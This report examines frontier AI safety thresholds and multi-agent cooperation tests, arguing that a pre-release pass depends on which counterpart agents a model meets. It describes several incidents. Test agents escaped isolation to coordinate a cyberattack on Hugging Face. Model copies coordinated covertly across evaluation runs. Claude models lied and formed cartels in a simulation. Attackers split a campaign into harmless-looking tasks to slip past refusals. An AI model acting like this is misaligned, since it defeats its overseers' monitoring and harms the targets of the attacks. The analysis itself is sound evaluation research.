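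Properties are still worth studying despite such results, because a property can help predict behavior without guaranteeing it. The Cooperative AI Foundation would keep simulated games to check the predictions. Researchers would measure the agents' properties, predict how a particular group will behave, and then run the group to see whether they were right.

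## What a numeric threshold fixed before release can establish

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before researchers can make such predictions reliably. Many therefore state in advance what would make them add safeguards or hold a model back. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several have since revised theirs.

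### The thresholds in use

Most thresholds describe a capability in words. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report published with the model, Anthropic asks whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons, and whether it could replace the few specialists who can develop new ones. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model meets the first description, so it treats Opus 5 as if it did and applies the safeguards.

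The thresholds come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which covers only the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most. None of the four threats Anthropic assessed for Opus 5 is specifically about how the model treats other agents.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research does involve a number. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. In its policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes such an acceleration as fitting two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April 2026 it clarified that this means doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, not just doubling its researchers' productivity.

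For Opus 5, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing them. It also checked whether capability scores were rising faster than before, and consulted partly published internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research. It found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September, reaches the same conclusion.

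Such a threshold is difficult to apply when the measurement is close to it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that METR had just estimated the acceleration of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. The estimate is for an internal model that Mowshowitz considers reasonably close in capability to Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, but Mowshowitz objects that, given METR's estimate, Anthropic cannot be confident in that decision.

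The acceleration also depends on the company's researchers, computers and agents, so the same model could double the pace in one laboratory and barely change it in another.

Anthropic used to rely on fixed pass marks too. In one automated research task, the model had to make code run faster, and a 300-fold speedup counted as equal to 40 hours of human effort. A model that fell short on such tasks probably could not speed up research much. Opus 5 achieved a 449-fold speedup and passed all but two of the tasks. This did not trigger safeguards, because a high score was never proof of danger, but the tasks could no longer rule it out. Anthropic still publishes the results but no longer bases its decision on them. In February, Anthropic had already written that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

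xAI has had a numeric limit on behaviour. In its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) made release conditional on two numbers. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

The framework that replaced it on 30 June 2026 contains neither limit. In it, xAI (2026) promises to keep risks at an acceptable level, with appropriate safety margins, but gives no figures. The company still measures dishonesty, and its *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 gives a rate of 1.90%, compared with 0.67% for Grok 4.5, on a version of MASK that does not count obvious role-play as lying. The rate nearly tripled but would still have been far below the old limit.

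### Multi-agent tests in system cards

System cards contain few multi-agent tests. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) names only two examples: a set of basic tests in the Opus 5 card, and Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation of competing businesses in which Claude models have lied and formed cartels.

Earlier Anthropic cards contain a little more. The Opus 4.5 card (Anthropic, 2025) has a section on multi-agent search. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes this test, in which Opus 4.5 directed other agents that could be the smaller models Haiku and Sonnet or more copies of Opus. The evaluator therefore varied the counterparts, although they all came from one company and worked on the same task. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports 86.57% for a multi-agent set-up on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information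 online, and 83.73% for the best single agent.

The Opus 5 card describes two ways of organising the agents. In one, five or ten copies of Opus 5 all see the full task and message each other, and one of them coordinates. In the other, a lead agent creates helpers, who see only the instructions it gives them. On BrowseComp, the team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 percentage points above the best single agent, and was about six times as fast as a single agent with the same total budget. On a test of rebuilding computer programs, a team of five reached the same score as a single agent in less than half the time.

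These results appear in the chapter on capabilities and have no pass mark, so none of them could have triggered a safeguard. They also come from self-play in a common-interest game, so they show that copies of Opus 5 can divide up work but provide little evidence of how the model would treat a competitor's agent or a counterpart that tried to exploit it.

The contents list of the Grok 4.6 card includes no multi-agent test. xAI states in its current framework that its evaluations focus on "individual model behaviors". The company takes its four main areas of risk from the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Conflict between agents is not a separate area, though loss of control could cover some cases of it. xAI also lists simulations among the methods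 it may use, but does not require any that involve other agents.

### Why a pass may not carry over

Suppose that a regulator did set a threshold for cooperation and required every agent to cooperate in at least 60% of rounds. An agent passes if

S(i;q) ≥ 0.6,

where S(i;q) is now its average cooperation rate. The rule fixes the right-hand side, but the left-hand side still depends on q.

Passing a numeric threshold before release establishes that an agent reaches that score with the counterparts in the test, in the proportions used there. After release, users and other companies decide which agents it encounters, and its own copies join the population. To conclude that it will still reach the threshold, the evaluator needs to know either that the two populations are similar or that the agent behaves much the same with every counterpart.

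Tit for tat's cooperation rate is 1 − 0.9d when a share d of its counterparts always defect. If the evaluator uses 30% defectors, tit for tat scores 73% and passes the threshold. If 60% of the agents it meets after release are defectors, it scores 46%, which is below the threshold.

Now suppose that the product sells well, so that half of all its encounters are with its own copies, with which it always cooperates. If defectors still make up 60% of the other half, they account for 30% of all encounters, and the score returns to 73%. With s as the share of encounters that are with copies, the cooperation rate is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 × (1 − s):

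| Share of encounters with its own copies | Cooperation rate | Verdict at a 60% mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46% | Fail |
| 25% | 59.5% | Fail |
| 50% | 73% | Pass |
| 75% | 86.5% | Pass |

The verdict changes at a share of about 26%. If agents meet at random, this share is the product's market share. The same agent would therefore fail if a small company released it, but a large company could sell it as safe. A competitor's agents would fare the same either way, because tit for tat cooperates with outsiders 46% of the time in every row.

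An agent that passes at release can also fail later as its own copies become more common. An agent might cooperate in 70% of rounds with other products but only 40% with its own copies, perhaps because the copies all try to exploit each other at the same moment. Its overall cooperation rate would fall below a 60% threshold once copies made up more than a third of its encounters.

Other people's decisions then change the population further. Tit for tat gives defection a lower payoff than cooperation, so the owners of defecting agents have a reason to replace them. If the new product always cooperated, defection would have a higher payoff, and defecting agents would probably become more common. The product would still cooperate 100% of the time, and so pass any cooperation threshold, both before and after the population changed.

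The population can change quickly for reasons unrelated to the tested agent. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models released by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba between 9 and 18 November. A test that ended on 8 November would have included none of them unless their developers had given the evaluator early access.

There is a limit to how far the score can move if the types of counterpart stay the same. Let D be the share of encounters that would have to change to turn the test population into the population in use. Let H and L be the agent's highest and lowest rates with any single type of counterpart. Each changed encounter can at most replace H with L, or L with H, so the score moves by no more than

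D × (H − L).

For tit for tat, H is 100% and L is 10%. Raising the share of defectors from 30% to 60% changes 30% of the encounters, so the score can move by at most 0.3 × 90, or 27 percentage points. It falls by exactly that much, from 73% to 46%.

### A test with unplanned counterparts

An evaluator may not know the population in its own test. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to break into computer systems. The agents were meant to be isolated from each other, but they found a way to exchange messages and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages or files and about 700 joined the attack. The test was designed for single agents, but each agent had about 1,200 potential counterparts.

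The counterparts influenced the agents' behaviour. Anderson describes agents that used attack methods others had shared, and agents that cited their peers' actions in their written reasoning as a reason to continue. The size of the effect is still unclear. Agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged misbehaviour that had begun without it. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models less likely to refuse cyberattacks, so the incident is a poor guide to how often released models would do the same.

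Some agents in this test relied on other agents' discoveries, so a success rate would not have measured what an agent can do alone, but keeping the agents apart would have left the abilities of a large group untested. The difference may be small for some tasks. Anderson mentions an experiment by Anthropic in which groups found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. He expects real attacks to benefit more from coordination, because attackers need to act before defenders respond.

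Hidden contact also affects the error margins. Evaluators usually repeat a test so that chance differences average out, and they treat the runs as independent. According to Anderson, the UK's AI Security Institute found that copies of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs. If a mistake or an idea spreads from one run to the next, a thousand runs may contain much less information than a thousand independent runs would.

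A group of agents can also do harm even if each agent would pass a test on its own. Anderson recounts how a hacking group had Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and give them to other Claude agents. A limit on how often a model answers dangerous requests, such as xAI's former limit of 1 in 20, would do little against this method because each request looks harmless.

The July incident had consequences, but no multi-agent threshold triggered them. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents of lost control, including this one. Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour rose from "very low" for Opus 5 in July to "low" for Opus 5.5 in September. In another September card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes its greater uncertainty to recent incidents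 in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Prompts, margins and tripwires

Single-agent scores also depend on how the test is run, and a defender of fixed thresholds might point out that nobody abandons thresholds for that reason. On a test of reading specialised charts, Opus 5 scored 29.6% without tools and 83.0% with them. On a benchmark of research reports, Anthropic notes that changing the AI judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, though the ranking of the systems stays the same.

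But the developer can often control these circumstances by testing a model with the tools it will ship with, or with the best tools available to find out the most the model can do. Overestimating a dangerous capability is safer than underestimating it, so it makes sense to test under the most favourable conditions. For cooperation, it is less clear which test conditions would be cautious. A reciprocating agent looks safe with friendly counterparts and dangerous with hostile ones, and neither result is an upper limit on risk. Counterparts also belong to other people, who may change them in response to the agent. The developer's control over capability tests is also incomplete, though, because customers often add tools and instructions that the developer never tested.

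A second proposal is to add a safety margin. If up to 30% of encounters might change after release, tit for tat must score 87% in the test to guarantee a score above 60% in use. The margin works when the agent cooperates at similar rates with different counterparts. An agent that cooperates in 95% of rounds with friendly counterparts and 85% with hostile ones stays above 60% in any mixture of the two.

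The margin makes the choice of test population matter more for an agent that reacts strongly to its counterparts. Tit for tat reaches 87% only if no more than about 14% of its counterparts are defectors. With 20% defectors, it scores 82% and fails, though its strategy is the same. No margin could protect it against every population, because it cooperates in only 10% of rounds when every counterpart defects. A stricter threshold would favour agents that cooperate with everybody, including those that exploit them.

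Margins are hard to justify even for single-agent tests. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer between tested and dangerous levels of scaling. In October 2024, it acknowledged that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence.

The best argument for a fixed number is that a crude threshold is better than none. A developer who names the number in advance cannot quietly change the standard after seeing the result. A bad result can also be informative whatever the population of counterparts. If an agent sabotages its counterparts in one realistic test, the evaluator knows the agent is able and willing to do so under those conditions, and can investigate without first knowing how common they are.

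The argument is a stronger reason to act on a fail than to rely on a pass. A loose or badly chosen limit can reassure people without reducing the risk much. When xAI first introduced its limit on dishonesty in 2025, the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK, the test it used, has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. Even with a better test, a pass would only have meant that the model lied less than half the time under the test's conditions. A cooperation threshold would have another problem, because high cooperation is sometimes harmful, as when sellers agree on prices or agents in a security test help each other cheat.

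A threshold fixed before release could be useful if crossing it leads to an investigation or extra safeguards, and staying below it does not count as clearance. The developer would still need separate evidence about the counterpart agents in deployment before claiming that the system is safe among them.

### Naming and dating the population

A regulator could include the counterpart population in the threshold. For example, it might require an agent to cooperate in at least 60% of rounds with a named set of counterparts, in stated proportions, using their versions from 1 November 2026. Anyone with access to those versions could then repeat the test and check the result.

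Researchers have long specified which counterpart agents their claims cover. Stone and colleagues compare ad hoc team players using a stated set of teammates, and Powers and Shoham's standard for learning agents requires the developer to specify a class of opponents. A threshold could do the same, but neither Anthropic's nor xAI's published thresholds do so for cooperation with other agents.

Somebody has to keep the counterparts available. Scripts and open-weight models, which anyone can download, are easy to preserve. Closed models run on the developer's servers, and the developer can withdraw them. TecAdmin gives 9 November 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Claude Fable 5.2, so anyone using it in a test could count on being able to repeat that test exactly for only about a year. A regulator could ask companies to store old versions for testing, but it would then depend on the companies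 for access and have to pay to run the models.

Publishing the list of counterpart agents also lets developers tune their agents to it. A secret pool, or a published recipe for generating one, as in Hanabi, would make the verdict harder for outsiders to reproduce. With a recipe, the threshold would have to allow for chance differences between pools.

A dated threshold gives a reproducible test of whether a new model does better or worse than last year's with the same counterparts. As those counterparts fall out of use, the result provides less evidence about current behaviour.

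### Marks for several populations

Evaluators could also test the agent in several populations and require it to pass in all of them. When encounters are between two agents, an agent that passes in every population will also pass in any mixture of them, because its score in a mixture is the average of its separate scores, weighted by each population's share of the mixture. For example, an agent that scores at least 60% in each of three populations will score at least 60% in every mixture of the three.

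The guarantee does not extend to larger groups, because mixing populations can create groups that none of the original populations contained. For example, a driver that copies the cars around it is safe when they all keep left or all keep right, but it cannot match all of them when some keep left and others keep right.

Each type of counterpart could also have its own threshold. For example, an agent might have to cooperate in at least 95% of rounds with counterparts that never defect first, and in no more than 20% with counterparts that always defect. Tit for tat passes both tests, with rates of 100% and 10%, and its market share affects neither result. An agent that always cooperates passes the first and fails the second. Setting thresholds for the response profile in this way would let readers see which test an agent had failed.

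Some evaluators already report results in a form that would allow such thresholds. Anthropic published its agents' accuracy at several rates of lying by a scout, and the organisers of the Melting Pot contest recommended separate rankings for each environment. Neither proposed these as conditions for release, so a regulator would have to choose the thresholds. Each threshold requires a judgement about how an agent should behave, including how far it should tolerate a counterpart that defects by mistake.

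More tests also cost more to run and produce more false alarms. If a sound agent has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests by chance alone, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. Evaluators can reduce false alarms by running more games per test, but the number of possible groups grows so quickly with the number of models that they could test only some of them.

### Expiry dates and retests

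A threshold result could also expire, either on a fixed date or when the population has changed by a certain amount. xAI's current framework comes closest to this. xAI promises a full assessment at least once a year and says that certain events may lead to smaller tests in between. These events include the release of an updated model, a serious incident, a change to a model's use or its integration into xAI's systems that materially increases risk, and any reason to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has materially changed.

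A competitor's release could fall under the last of these, but xAI would have to decide that the change was material. The framework gives no measure of how different the surrounding agents have to be for a change to count as material. It also doesn't require the new test to include those agents, so xAI could repeat its single-agent evaluations and still meet its own rule.

The margin by which an agent passed could give a more definite rule for when its result expires. In the example, tit for tat scored 73%, 13 percentage points above the threshold. In the worst case, the agent never cooperates with new counterparts, and they replace ones with which it always cooperated. Its score then falls by one percentage point for every 1% of encounters that are with newcomers, so the result should expire once newcomers account for 13% of encounters. An agent that passed with 61% would need a new test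 once they account for 1%.

This rule assumes the agent's behaviour with the old counterparts stays the same, so an updated agent would need its own test. It also doesn't account for sampling error, which would reduce the margin further.

Frequent retests can lower the quality of testing. In October 2024, after completing one round of evaluations three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Repeating a large multi-agent test after each of the eight releases in November 2026 would have been impractical. A rule that bases retests on a new model's share of encounters avoids this, since the model matters only once agents meet it often.

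Retests also come after release, when the agent may already have caused harm and customers may depend on it. A developer could reduce this risk by first releasing the agent to a limited group and measuring which counterparts it meets. xAI's framework already allows staged release to trusted users, although an agent used by a small, selected group may meet different counterparts than one used by the general public.

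Any rule of this kind needs data on which agents meet each other. A developer can count some of the encounters between its own agents, but it may not be able to tell which model is behind another party's messages. Developers would have to label their agents and either share records with each other, which might reveal customers' business, or give the records to a regulator that could total the encounters.
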